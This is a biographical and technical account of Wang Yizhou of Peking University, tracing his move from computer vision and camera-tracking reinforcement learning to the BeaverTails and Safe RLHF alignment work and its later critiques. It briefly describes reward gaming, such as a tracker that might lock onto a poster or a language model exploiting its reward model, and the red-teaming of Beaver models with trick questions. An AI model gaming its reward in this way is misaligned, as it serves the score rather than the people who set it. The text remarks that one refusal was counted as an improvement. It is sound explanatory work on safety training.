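# Wang Yizhou of Peking University: career and path to AI alignment research

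## Education, posts and long-standing collaborators

Wang Yizhou (王亦洲) is a professor of computer science at Peking University in Beijing. He publishes as Yizhou Wang, and most of his 200-odd papers concern computer vision, which aims to get machines to interpret images and video. In 2023 he co-authored three works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values: BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about language-model answers; Safe RLHF, a method for training language models; and a long survey of alignment research. Song-Chun Zhu, his co-author since 2002, and Yaodong Yang, his co-author since 2022, appear repeatedly in the account of his move into alignment.

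He is easy to confuse with the international-relations scholar Wang Yizhou (王逸舟), who was also a professor at Peking University. Their names sound identical in Mandarin, including the tones, and both men have held Boya professorships, which are named chairs at the university. Peking University's *王逸舟* profile lists the other Wang's 1988 doctorate in law and his specialism in Chinese diplomacy. The other Wang taught there from 2009 to 2022 and is now a dean at Nanjing University, according to Peking University's *Wang Yizhou* (2025). Readers are most likely to confuse the two when they see remarks on AI governance or on relations between China and the United States, which either man might plausibly have made.

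### Career and posts

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Tsinghua University in 1996. He then spent two years in Singapore as a computer systems consultant for Hewlett-Packard. Peking University's *WANG Yizhou* profile lists this job, but the shorter biographies omit it. By May 2002 he was publishing from Ohio State University, and in 2005 he received a PhD in computer science from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). That July he joined the research staff of Xerox's PARC laboratory in Palo Alto, where he worked in a group on perceptual document analysis. He moved to Peking University in December 2007 and has been there since.

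On arrival he founded the Computer Vision and Digital Art lab in the university's Institute of Digital Media. In his description for Peking University, the lab seeks a mathematical account of what makes human vision so robust and efficient, and treats art as both a source of ideas and an application. One early project annotated traditional Chinese paintings for a virtual exhibition. The lab later began working on cameras and other agents that learn by trial and error, but he does not mention AI safety or alignment in describing its aims.

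Establishing his current posts takes some care because Peking University has at least four profiles of him, all undated and evidently from different years. The oldest seems to be the School of Computer Science's entry, *Wang, Yizhou*, which credits him with just over 100 papers and lists him as vice director of the Institute of Digital Media "since 2010". Two of the other three put his total above 200 papers. None of the three mentions the Digital Media post, and all list him instead as vice director of the Center on Frontiers of Computing Studies (CFCS), a research centre within the university.

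He held that second post by 2018, when it was listed in *王亦洲* (2018), a profile from Communication University of China, a Beijing university where he supervised doctoral students part-time. He still held it when Peking University compiled a list of his publications up to mid-2024. He probably remains vice director of CFCS in 2026, though the evidence doesn't extend to that year. The Digital Media title looks out of date.

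His Boya chair is harder to date. The title appears in the heading of a Peking University profile whose publications end in 2019, so he may have held it by then, but the university could have changed the heading later without updating the list. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Institute for AI), where Yang's alignment team works, also includes him on its faculty pages. That listing is weak evidence of anything more than an affiliation, because Peking University's *Yizhou Wang* page there leaves the department field blank and otherwise repeats his CFCS biography.

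Wang's main honour is a large grant he won in 2016 from the National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars, one of the most competitive awards for mid-career scientists in China. It funded a project on the perceptual mechanisms and computation of image structure from January 2017 to December 2021. The Communication University of China also lists grants going back to 2009 for work on visual attention, patterns of motion in video, and video compression modelled on human sight. As of 2018, every grant on that list was for vision research. He also won or shared a third-class Beijing science and technology prize in 2012.

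### Song-Chun Zhu and the early papers

Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯) is a computer scientist and applied mathematician who received his doctorate from Harvard in 1996 under the mathematician David Mumford. He taught at Ohio State before moving to UCLA in 2002, and he co-wrote nine of the ten oldest papers in Wang's CFCS publication list. He and Wang began working together before Zhu moved to UCLA, and their conference paper of May 2002 lists both at Ohio State. By October 2003, when *Modeling textured motion* (Wang and Zhu, 2003) extended that research, both were in Los Angeles.

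Wang and Song-Chun Zhu wrote papers together, but it is unclear whether Zhu supervised Wang's PhD. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists three doctoral students for Zhu, and Wang is not one of them. The list is incomplete, though, as it omits Adrian Barbu, whom Zhu did supervise.

*A Generative Method for Textured Motion* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) is typical of those papers. Wang and Zhu wanted a computer to make sense of videos of falling snow, flocks of birds, fireworks and waterfalls, scenes in which many small things move in roughly similar ways. Existing graphics software could replay such footage convincingly by splicing it at well-chosen points, but it had no representation of a snowflake as an object. Wang and Zhu built a generative model, which describes how the video is produced from hidden variables that the program has to infer from real footage.

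The program starts by rewriting every frame as a sum of simple shapes (blobs, bars and edges, at 8 sizes and 12 orientations):

*I* = α₁*b*₁ + α₂*b*₂ + … + α*ₙb*ₙ + noise

Here *I* is the image, each *b* is one of the shapes, and each α is its strength. About 100 shapes give a rough version of a frame of snow, and 800 give a very precise one. The program then groups shapes that keep occurring side by side into moving elements, which Wang and Zhu call movetons. In their examples, a snowflake takes three shapes and a bird takes seven.

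To follow a moveton through the video, the program assumes that its state at any moment depends on the two frames before:

*x*(*t*) = *A x*(*t*−1) + *B x*(*t*−2) + *C* + noise

The state *x* describes position and appearance, and the program fits *A*, *B* and *C* to the footage. It also learns two maps of where movetons tend to appear and where they vanish. For the snow sequence, the maps show flakes appearing mostly at the upper right and vanishing around the lower left.

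The program can then generate new footage, which a user can edit by changing the learned model. Wang and Zhu made the fireworks display busier by changing the map of starting points. Learning from 30 frames took 10 to 20 minutes on a Pentium 4 computer. They tested the method on four sequences and showed the synthetic videos next to the real ones, but did not compare them quantitatively with other methods, so the results illustrate the method without establishing that it is better than the alternatives.

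*What are Textons?*, a companion paper from the same conference by Zhu, Guo and colleagues, including Wang, applied similar thinking to still images. They tried to define "textons" mathematically, as the smallest units that the eye is supposed to pick out before conscious attention starts. They compared textons to atoms, and the simple shapes that form them to protons, neutrons and electrons. *Perceptual Scale-Space and Its application* (Wang, Bahrami and Zhu, 2011), a later paper from the UCLA years first presented in 2005, deals with the information lost as an image's resolution drops.

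None of this involves rewards, human preferences or language. It mattered to Wang's later career mostly because it connected him with Zhu. After Wang moved to Beijing, the two continued to publish together occasionally, with two joint papers in 2013 and one in 2015. Wang's list of selected publications includes no more joint papers until 2022, by which time Zhu had also moved to Beijing.

### Zhu's return and Yang's team

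Zhu returned to China in September 2020 to set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). BIGAI's *About Us* page describes it as a non-profit research organisation affiliated with Peking University, Tsinghua University and other academic institutions. He also took charge of Peking University's Institute for AI. A biography in the World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) lists him as head of both institutes and dean of the university's school of AI.

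These bodies are connected largely through Zhu. In 2021 he launched paired undergraduate programmes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua, which Peking University's *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！* described as an attempt to train AI generalists. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University founded a state key laboratory for general AI, again with Zhu as director. Wang is vice director of CFCS, a separate centre, so his own connection to Zhu's side of the university is his faculty listing at the Institute for AI and the papers.

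In a March 2025 feature in *Science*, which BIGAI republished as *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, Zhu argued that today's popular AI models are not truly intelligent because they depend on big data and massive computing power. He prefers what BIGAI calls "small data, big tasks", meaning systems that learn a lot from little data, using principles from cognitive science and child development. Language-model alignment research developed at an institute he runs, but it does not obviously follow from his own programme, and Yang is its more direct source.

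Yaodong Yang (杨耀东) earned his doctorate at University College London and taught at King's College London before he joined Peking University's Institute for AI. He specialised in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learners cooperate or compete in one environment. He built a team working on alignment at the institute and leads a centre there for AI safety and governance.

Wang's publication list from Peking University includes three papers with Yang. The first, from late 2022, introduced MATE, a test environment in which cameras learn to track moving targets together. It was unrelated to language models, and Zhu was also a co-author. The other two papers are BeaverTails and Safe RLHF. Xuehai Pan and Mickel Liu, MATE's first two authors, worked on both. Wang, Yang and Zhu also co-wrote the alignment survey, whose 2026 journal version is listed in dblp's *Song-Chun Zhu* bibliography.

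### Alignment, reinforcement learning and RLHF

AI alignment is hard mainly because nobody can write down human intentions and values in full. A language model trained only to predict the next word of internet text learns a great deal, but it may continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Its developers have to find a way to convey what they want, including the many exceptions that people take for granted. They also need the model to keep behaving that way in situations that never came up in training and when no one is checking.

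Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. The agent observes its situation, acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Later rewards count as well as immediate ones, usually at a discount, so the agent maximises a sum such as *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. A camera that earns a point for every moment it keeps a walking person in view can learn to turn and follow without anyone programming the movements. But training reinforces whatever earns points, even if it doesn't serve the purpose the points were meant for, so if a poster of a person earned the same points, the camera might well settle on the poster.

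Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its answers. People look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

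Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards higher scores. Developers normally add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, because otherwise the language model tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates. A single score also has to cover everything people care about, which is difficult when a request is dangerous, because the most helpful answer may be the most harmful one and a flat refusal is harmless but unhelpful.

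## Research before 2023, from computer vision to learning agents

For its first decade at Peking University, Wang's lab worked mostly on how people and machines see. It took up reinforcement learning around 2017, the year the technique first appears in titles on the publication list that the university hosts for him, in two papers. The lab's work on eye movements in 2010 and 2011 had something in common with reinforcement learning.

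### Predicting where people look

People looking at a photograph settle on some spots and skip others. Vision researchers call the pull of a spot its saliency. *Measuring Visual Saliency by Site Entropy Rate* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2010), whose first author is Wei Wang, treats saliency as a matter of how information spreads between neurons. The program runs a set of learned filters over the image, each of which responds to one small pattern, and gets a map of where each pattern occurs. It then links every location on a map to every other and lets an imaginary signal hop between them at random. The score of location *i* on that map is

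*S*(*i*) = −π(*i*) × Σⱼ *P*(*i*→*j*) log *P*(*i*→*j*)

Here π(*i*) is the long-run share of time the signal spends at *i*, and *P*(*i*→*j*) is the chance that it hops from *i* to *j*. The negated sum is large when the next hop is hard to predict. A location therefore scores highly if the signal often visits it and spreads widely from there. A location's saliency is the total of its scores from all the maps.

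Such a map has no order in it, but people look at one thing after another, because only the centre of the eye sees sharply. A year later Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Simulating Human Saccadic Scanpaths on Natural Images*, modelled the sequence. Their program starts in the middle of the picture and repeats four steps:

1. Blur the picture everywhere except around the point the eye is on, and run the filters over it. The responses, *v*, stand for what the eye picks up in one glance.
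2. Update the memory with *m*(*t*) = max(*v*(*t*), ε*m*(*t*−1)), where ε is the share of the old memory that survives.
3. Subtract the memory from the filter responses to the fully sharp picture. The remainder is the detail that the viewer has not taken in or has forgotten.
4. Score the remainder by site entropy rate and jump to a high-scoring spot, usually within 20 degrees, since over 90% of human jumps were that short.

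Wei Wang and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they looked at 20 pictures for three seconds each. The program's gaze paths were closer to the human ones than those of two methods that rely on a fixed saliency map. It predicted where people looked, regardless of order, with a score of 0.7183, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. That was only slightly higher than the 0.7081 for site entropy rate alone, the lab's earlier measure. A widely used model from 1998 scored 0.6706.

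Forgetting mattered a good deal. With ε at 0, the simulated eye moved back and forth between two or three spots, and with ε at 1, it rarely returned to a spot. A value of 0.7 matched people best, but the researchers chose it on the same 20 pictures they used for testing, which probably makes the match look a little better than it is.

A note in Wang's publication list describes this as "a reinforcement learning type of computational cognitive model". The program somewhat resembles a reinforcement learning agent in that it acts, observes, and seeks new information much as an agent seeks reward. But it never learns from that reward. Its rule for choosing the next spot is fixed and looks one jump ahead. The list runs to 2024, so the description may well have been added in hindsight.

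### Noisy human judgements

Three other papers on the Peking University list seem closer to RLHF, judging by their titles. One from 2016, by Yanwei Fu, Wang and others, is about predicting subjective properties of images from crowd workers' pairwise comparisons. The other two are from 2019. Max-MIG deals with learning from crowds, and L_DMI with training neural networks on unreliable labels. Similar problems arise in training a reward model when people disagree or make mistakes.

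There is only weak evidence that these papers influenced the alignment work. They resemble it, but Wang is the only person who worked on any of them and also on BeaverTails or Safe RLHF. A 2020 paper on estimating bone age also dealt with label noise. It is part of the lab's large output on medical imaging, which also covers mammograms, brain tumours and lung cancer.

### A camera that learns to follow

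Most tracking software marks a chosen object's position in each frame of an existing video. On a robot or drone, the camera also has to move to keep the object in view. Engineers usually added a separate camera controller to the tracker, and the two were hard to tune together. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Active Object Tracking via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced both with one neural network that takes in video frames and outputs a movement. Wenhan Luo and Peng Sun worked at Tencent's AI lab. Their co-authors included Wang and Fangwei Zhong of Peking University. Zhong also co-wrote most of the later camera papers from Wang's lab.

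The network learned inside a version of the video game Doom, where it had to follow a monster around using six moves, such as turning left or going forward. At each step it earned the reward

*r* = *A* − (√(*x*² + (*y* − *d*)²) / *c* + λ|*a*|)

where *x* is how far the monster is to the side, *y* how far it is in front, and *a* the angle it has turned relative to the camera. The other letters are constants. The reward peaks at *A* when the monster is straight ahead at distance *d* with no rotation, and falls as it drifts away from there. The network saw only pixels, but the game engine knew *x*, *y* and *a* exactly, so the researchers could write the reward down as a formula.

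The training method, actor-critic, has the network output the probabilities of the possible moves and a forecast of the reward to come. Training makes a move more likely if it leads to more reward than forecast, and less likely if it leads to less. To keep the network from memorising one map, Luo and colleagues used 21 variations of the starting position and mirrored each one, for a total of 42 variants.

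On an unfamiliar map with sharp turns, the tracker kept up for an average of 2,987 steps of a possible 3,000. The best of four conventional trackers, with a simple controller attached, kept up for 388. In one run, when the monster went out of view, the tracker kept turning right until it found the monster again.

These conventional trackers were fairly old, and Luo and colleagues said they were not trying to outperform the best tracking software. The learned tracker's advantage also shrank in more realistic scenes. When the map, target and path were all new, Meanshift, one of the conventional trackers, lasted all 3,000 steps, while the learned tracker averaged about 2,565.

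Luo, Sun and colleagues (2018) put the tracker on a wheeled robot for the journal version, *End-to-end Active Object Tracking and Its Real-world Deployment via Reinforcement Learning*. They still trained it entirely in simulation, with random textures, lighting, routes and walking speeds. It followed a person successfully in 10 of 10 runs in a room and 9 of 10 on a rooftop, where a run failed if the person was out of the picture for three seconds. The room was a fair test because it had a reflective glass wall and a poster of a man who looked similar to the target. But the person walked a set route in each place, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the tracker would perform in other surroundings. A version that could choose any speed, instead of picking from nine fixed moves, succeeded in only 7 of 10 runs in each place.

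### Teams of cameras

Several cameras need to coordinate so that two don't follow the same target while another goes unwatched. *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination for Enhancing Target Coverage in Directional Sensor Networks* (Xu, Zhong and Wang, 2020) studies this problem with sensors that stay in one place and can only turn. The main measure is the coverage rate, the percentage of targets covered. In its method, HiT-MAC, a central coordinator assigns targets to sensors, and each sensor learns to follow the ones it is assigned. The drawback is that the sensors have to send the coordinator everything they observe.

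*ToM2C* (2021), by Yuanfei Wang, Zhong and colleagues, removed the coordinator. It draws on theory of mind, the term in psychology for the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. Each sensor uses the other sensors' positions and the directions they face to estimate what they can see, then predicts which targets each of them will choose. Next, it decides which sensors to message. Each message contains only the sender's prediction of the recipient's goals, such as a 90% chance that the recipient will take target 3. Finally, the sensor picks its own targets using what it has observed, inferred and received.

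During training, the other sensors' real choices serve as the correct answers. Let *g* be 1 if a sensor takes a given target and 0 if it does not, and let *p* be the predicted probability. The penalty for the prediction is

−[*g* log *p* + (1 − *g*) log(1 − *p*)]

which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and very large for a confident wrong one. Yuanfei Wang and colleagues also cut down on messages. They compared each sensor's choice with and without the messages it received, and trained the system to drop links that made almost no difference.

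With four sensors and five targets, ToM2C earned a reward of 75. The best competing method earned 71, and three others, including HiT-MAC, earned about 66. A search program with access to the whole scene reached 80. ToM2C also needed far less bandwidth than the competing methods that communicate, because it sends only predicted goals instead of observations. HiT-MAC did slightly better than ToM2C in a simpler task, where seven agents had to spread out over seven landmarks.

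Removing the prediction module hurt performance more than removing the messages, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the module was the main source of the gains. But removing the module also disrupts the messaging, so the comparison does not isolate the module's effect. This is also theory of mind only in a narrow sense, because the sensors are identical, share one reward, and learn from each other's true goals during training. Working out what a person wants is much harder, and the lab came closer to that problem in its later research on language models.

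### MATE, a game between cameras and targets

The targets in HiT-MAC's simulation move at random, with no obstacles to hide behind. Pan, Liu and colleagues turned the targets into opponents in *MATE* (2022). Their game takes place in a flat square with a warehouse in each corner. The targets are vehicles that carry cargo between the warehouses. Some are twice as fast as others but carry half as much. The cameras are fixed in place but can turn and zoom. Zooming out gives a camera a wider but shorter view, so the area it covers stays the same.

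By default, the cameras' reward is the share of targets they detect, averaged over the game. The targets earn a fixed fee for each delivery plus a bounty, which shrinks over time and further if a camera detects the target. A user can also make the game zero-sum, so that the cameras lose whatever the targets gain.

Pan and colleagues used the game to compare existing algorithms and found that limited sight seriously hindered some of them. In one test, four targets learned to evade two cameras that followed fixed rules. With IPPO, an algorithm in which each agent learns on its own, letting the targets see only what was nearby cut their reward by about 0.35 on a normalised scale. MAPPO, which adds an evaluator that sees the whole game during training, performed well despite this restriction. With eight targets and four cameras, IPPO failed even when the targets could see everything. When the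 targets could send each other messages, some took on distinct roles, including distracting the cameras.

The researchers also measured exploitability, or how much a team's opponents could gain by switching to their best reply to it. They averaged this over both sides, so if the cameras could gain 0.2 and the targets 0.1, exploitability would be 0.15. Teams that had trained against each other's changing strategies were mostly less exploitable than teams that had trained against fixed opponents.

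Pan and colleagues warned that others might misuse tracking technology for "repressive surveillance", and condemned such uses. Misuse of a working system is a separate problem from alignment.

### Xuehai Pan and Mickel Liu

MATE matters to Wang's later career mainly because he made it with Yang, Pan and Liu, who went on to work with him on language models. Wang is the last author, a position that often goes to a senior researcher. However, Zhong and Yang share an "equal advising" credit in a footnote, so they may have guided the project more closely than he did.

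Pan and Liu's next paper with Wang, *Proactive Multi-Camera Collaboration for 3D Human Pose Estimation*, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023. It describes flying cameras that position themselves around a moving crowd to work out how people are holding their bodies. Pan and Liu share equal credit with Hai Ci, and Zhong and Wang are the other authors. According to Liu, each camera acts in its own interest, and a reward based on the Shapley value encourages them to collaborate.

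The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Each member's share is the average of what it adds over every order in which the members could join. Suppose camera A scores 6 alone, camera B scores 4 alone, and together they score 8. A adds 6 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its share is 5. B adds 4 or 2, so its share is 3.

Liu, who went on to a PhD at the University of Washington, names both Wang and Yang as mentors for a master's degree at Peking University. Pan's GitHub profile, XuehaiPan, describes a PhD student at CFCS who is interested in multi-agent systems and "working on LLMs and AI Alignment", but it names no supervisor. MATE lists Pan, Liu and Wang at the School of Computer Science and CFCS, while Yang's university affiliations are the School of Intelligence Science and Technology and the Institute for AI. Wang is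 therefore more likely than Yang to be Pan's supervisor, but this is unconfirmed.

Both students had begun working on safety with Yang before BeaverTails. dblp, a computer science bibliography, dates the preprint of the pose paper to March 2023. OmniSafe followed in May. It is a software toolkit for safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise reward while keeping a separately measured cost under a limit. Pan, Liu, Yang, Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai are among its authors, but Wang is not. Wang had published a related method in 2020, for reinforcement learning with several objectives, but his co-authors were Diqi Chen and Wen Gao. BeaverTails followed in July 2023, with Ji, Liu, Dai and Pan as its first four authors and Wang and Yang as its last two.

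## BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, the language-model safety work of 2023

Wang's two papers on making language models safer drew on safe reinforcement learning, a speciality of Yang's team. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), on which Yang was corresponding author, collected dozens of safe reinforcement learning algorithms in one software package and tested it on simulated ants, swimmers and walkers. OpenAI's earlier toolkit had only four algorithms and had not been updated since 2019. The team later applied one of OmniSafe's algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian, to language models.

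The team first released code for Safe RLHF on 15 May 2023, according to the project's description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Safe RLHF*. The BeaverTails dataset paper and three trained models, all called Beaver, followed in July, and the Safe RLHF paper in October. The two projects therefore seem to have developed side by side.

### Who did what

Wang and Yang are both corresponding authors on *BeaverTails*, a role that often goes to a paper's senior researchers. Yang is the only corresponding author on *Safe RLHF*. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists two affiliations for Wang, the Institute for AI and CFCS in the School of Computer Science, and only the first for Yang. The conference version of *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lists only the School of Computer Science for Wang, and the Center for AI Safety and Governance at the Institute for AI for Yang.

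Among the students, Pan and Liu, who had built camera games with Wang, were at the School of Computer Science. Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai (also known as Josef Dai) and Ruiyang Sun were at the Institute for AI. Ji, Liu and Dai share first authorship of BeaverTails, and Dai, Pan, Sun and Ji share first authorship of Safe RLHF.

The project description names Wang as an adviser to Dai, Ji, Pan and Sun. This and his corresponding authorship are decent evidence that he helped supervise the work. Neither is evidence of which ideas were his, and the technical starting point was clearly closer to Yang's research than to his own.

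### How BeaverTails separates help from harm

Many of the questions in BeaverTails come from a collection of conversations, published by Anthropic in 2022, in which people tried to provoke an AI assistant into harmful replies. For the first version of the dataset, Ji and colleagues took the opening question of each conversation and used Alpaca-7B, a small language model from Stanford, to write several answers. Over 70 paid annotators then judged the answers in two stages.

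In the first stage, an annotator checks a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial and property crime
- privacy violation
- drugs and weapons
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
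- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

In BeaverTails, a question-answer pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of the harm categories. Annotators judge the question and answer together, so a question about shoplifting can still be part of a safe pair if the answer warns against it.

In the second stage, the annotator sees several answers to one question and ranks them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a detailed recipe for an illegal drug should rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. The only link between the stages is a rule that safe answers always rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness.

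The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 question-answer pairs with safety labels and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. The first figure includes repeats, because an average of 3.34 people labelled each of the 99,734 distinct pairs. The labellers judged 55.36% of the pairs unsafe.

Annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 62.39% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 60.91% on which was less harmful. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the safety labels are much more reliable than the rankings.

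Ji and colleagues also acknowledged that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. This probably matters most for categories like politics, where people in different countries disagree about what is harmful. The hiring process may have narrowed the range further, since for Safe RLHF a local firm tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 whose answers matched the researchers' at least 90% of the time.

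### Was it worth separating the two?

Ji and colleagues tested this by asking annotators for a single overall ranking and training a model on that instead. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, this model's answers beat Alpaca-7B's 65.07% of the time for helpfulness and 68.64% for harmlessness, compared with 85.57% and 82.57% for the model trained on separate rankings. The two models also had different training algorithms, so separate rankings may not account for all of the difference.

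Dai and colleagues also argued that people find separate questions easier to answer. In their data, annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when judging both at once. The larger BeaverTails dataset doesn't support this, since its agreement rates for separate rankings are close to the 61.65% for combined judgments.

### Reward, cost and the multiplier λ

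Safe RLHF trains two scorers on these judgements. The reward model is the usual one from RLHF, except that it learns only from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns how harmful an answer is, and it uses the safety labels as well as the harmlessness rankings. For each pair of answers, training tries to minimise

−log σ(*C*₁ − *C*₂) − log σ(*s*₁*C*₁) − log σ(*s*₂*C*₂)

Here *C*₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer and *C*₂ the cost of the other. Each *s* is +1 if annotators labelled the corresponding answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. As in ordinary RLHF, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns a score into a probability. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The remaining terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, which makes zero the threshold between them. A cost of +3 corresponds to a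 95% chance that an answer is harmful, and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance.

A cost model trained on rankings alone matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time, and its scores for safe and unsafe answers overlapped almost completely. When training also used the labels, the first cost model matched them 95.62% of the time, though the figure fell to about 85% in the next two rounds of training.

Dai and colleagues wanted the highest average reward at which every single answer had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a limit on every possible answer, so they limited the average instead:

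maximise *J*_R = average *R*, subject to *J*_C = average *C* + *d* ≤ 0

*R* is the reward and *d* is a safety margin. The margin was 0 in the first round and 3 in the other two, so the average cost in those two rounds had to be −3 or lower.

To solve this, they rewrote the limit as a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−*J*_R(θ) + λ*J*_C(θ)]

The symbol θ stands for the language model's parameters. Training alternates between the two. It adjusts θ to raise reward and lower cost at the current λ, and then adjusts λ itself:

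ln λ(new) = ln λ + αλ*J*_C

λ rises when the average cost is above the limit (*J*_C is positive) and falls when the cost is below it, which gives helpfulness more weight. For example, if λ is 1, the step size α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises by about 8%.

Suppose the model could give answer A, with a reward of 2 and a cost of +3, or answer B, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. Each answer's score is its reward minus λ times its cost, so A scores 2 − 3λ and B scores 1 + 2λ. At λ = 0.1, A scores higher, with 1.7 to B's 1.2. The scores are equal at λ = 0.2, and above that B scores higher, with 3 to A's −1 at λ = 1.

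### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B. In each round they collected new answers, had people judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model with trick questions and added the successful ones to the training prompts. The first Beaver model, for example, refused to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed knives and guns.

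After three rounds, the share of answers that annotators labelled harmful had dropped from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges compared the models' answers in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The final model rated 363.86 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps mean winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 and 268.31 points.

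Dai and colleagues wrote some of the test questions themselves, took others from public datasets and reserved a tenth of their trick questions for testing. Their idea of harm also shaped the result. In one successful attack, they asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. The second Beaver model answered and the third refused. They counted the refusal as an improvement, though a student preparing for a debate might have found an answer useful.

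The researchers also tested whether λ needed to change during training. They trained seven other models with a fixed weight on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but Safe RLHF still beat them. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the value where λ settles should favour the same answers, so the advantage probably comes from λ changing during training, or from the best fixed weight lying between the values they tried. Either way, developers using Safe RLHF don't have to search for the weight by hand.

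Each round took about three weeks of annotation and checking, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training. The annotation cost around $70,000 in total and the equipment about $120,000. The results date from 2023 and come from a model with 7 billion parameters that initially answered about half of the test questions harmfully. It handled only single questions, not conversations, and Dai and colleagues noted that a newer base model, Llama 2, was already available. The results therefore don't show how safe current models are.

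### The trouble with an average

The main objection to Safe RLHF is that it limits only the average cost, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. Three answers with costs of +3, −2 and −2 average about −0.33, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the first is harmful. The safety margin helps, since that set would fail a limit of −3, but costs of +3, −6 and −6 would still pass. Dai and colleagues knew that they had replaced a limit on every answer with a weaker one, but they did not test how much this mattered.

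Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this problem, which they call "safety compensation", in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. One experiment started with a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with an average limit did not make it safer.

Their own method, RePO, replaces each cost *C* with max(*C*, 0), so a very safe answer earns no credit to spend elsewhere. The costs +3, −2 and −2 become 3, 0 and 0, and the average of 1 now breaks the limit. Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two small models:

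| Starting model | Safety training | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

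The flaw is clearest in the Llama result with Safe RLHF, where the average cost was far below zero but nearly a quarter of the answers were unsafe. On Alpaca, Safe RLHF and RePO reached similar average costs, but Safe RLHF left more than twice as many unsafe answers. However, RePO has another advantage in that its penalty weight can only rise, so it may simply penalize unsafe answers more heavily.

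When Peng and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF model, GPT-4 judged barely half of its answers safe, whereas Dai and colleagues had reported that 2.45% were harmful. Peng and colleagues used a different judge and took most of their questions from other test sets, and they may not have used the third-round Beaver. Still, the gap suggests that the original figure depended heavily on the choice of questions and judges.

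Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, raised a different problem with Safe RLHF, which does not guarantee that a model will meet even the average limit on new questions. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost. It then tests the model on questions held back from training and rejects it unless the average is under the limit with a chosen level of confidence. This makes the limit more dependable, but it still applies to the average, so safe answers can offset harmful ones.

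Both fixes also rely on a learned cost model. If that model scores a harmful answer as safe, neither a per-answer penalty nor a statistical test on its scores will detect the error.

Other researchers have kept reward and cost separate but changed how they combine them. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) was an early attempt to do this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the changing λ with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer. The same paper describes RAD, a 2026 method that addresses the offsetting problem more directly than HC-RLHF by constraining the whole distribution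 of costs instead of the average.

### Later use of the data and method

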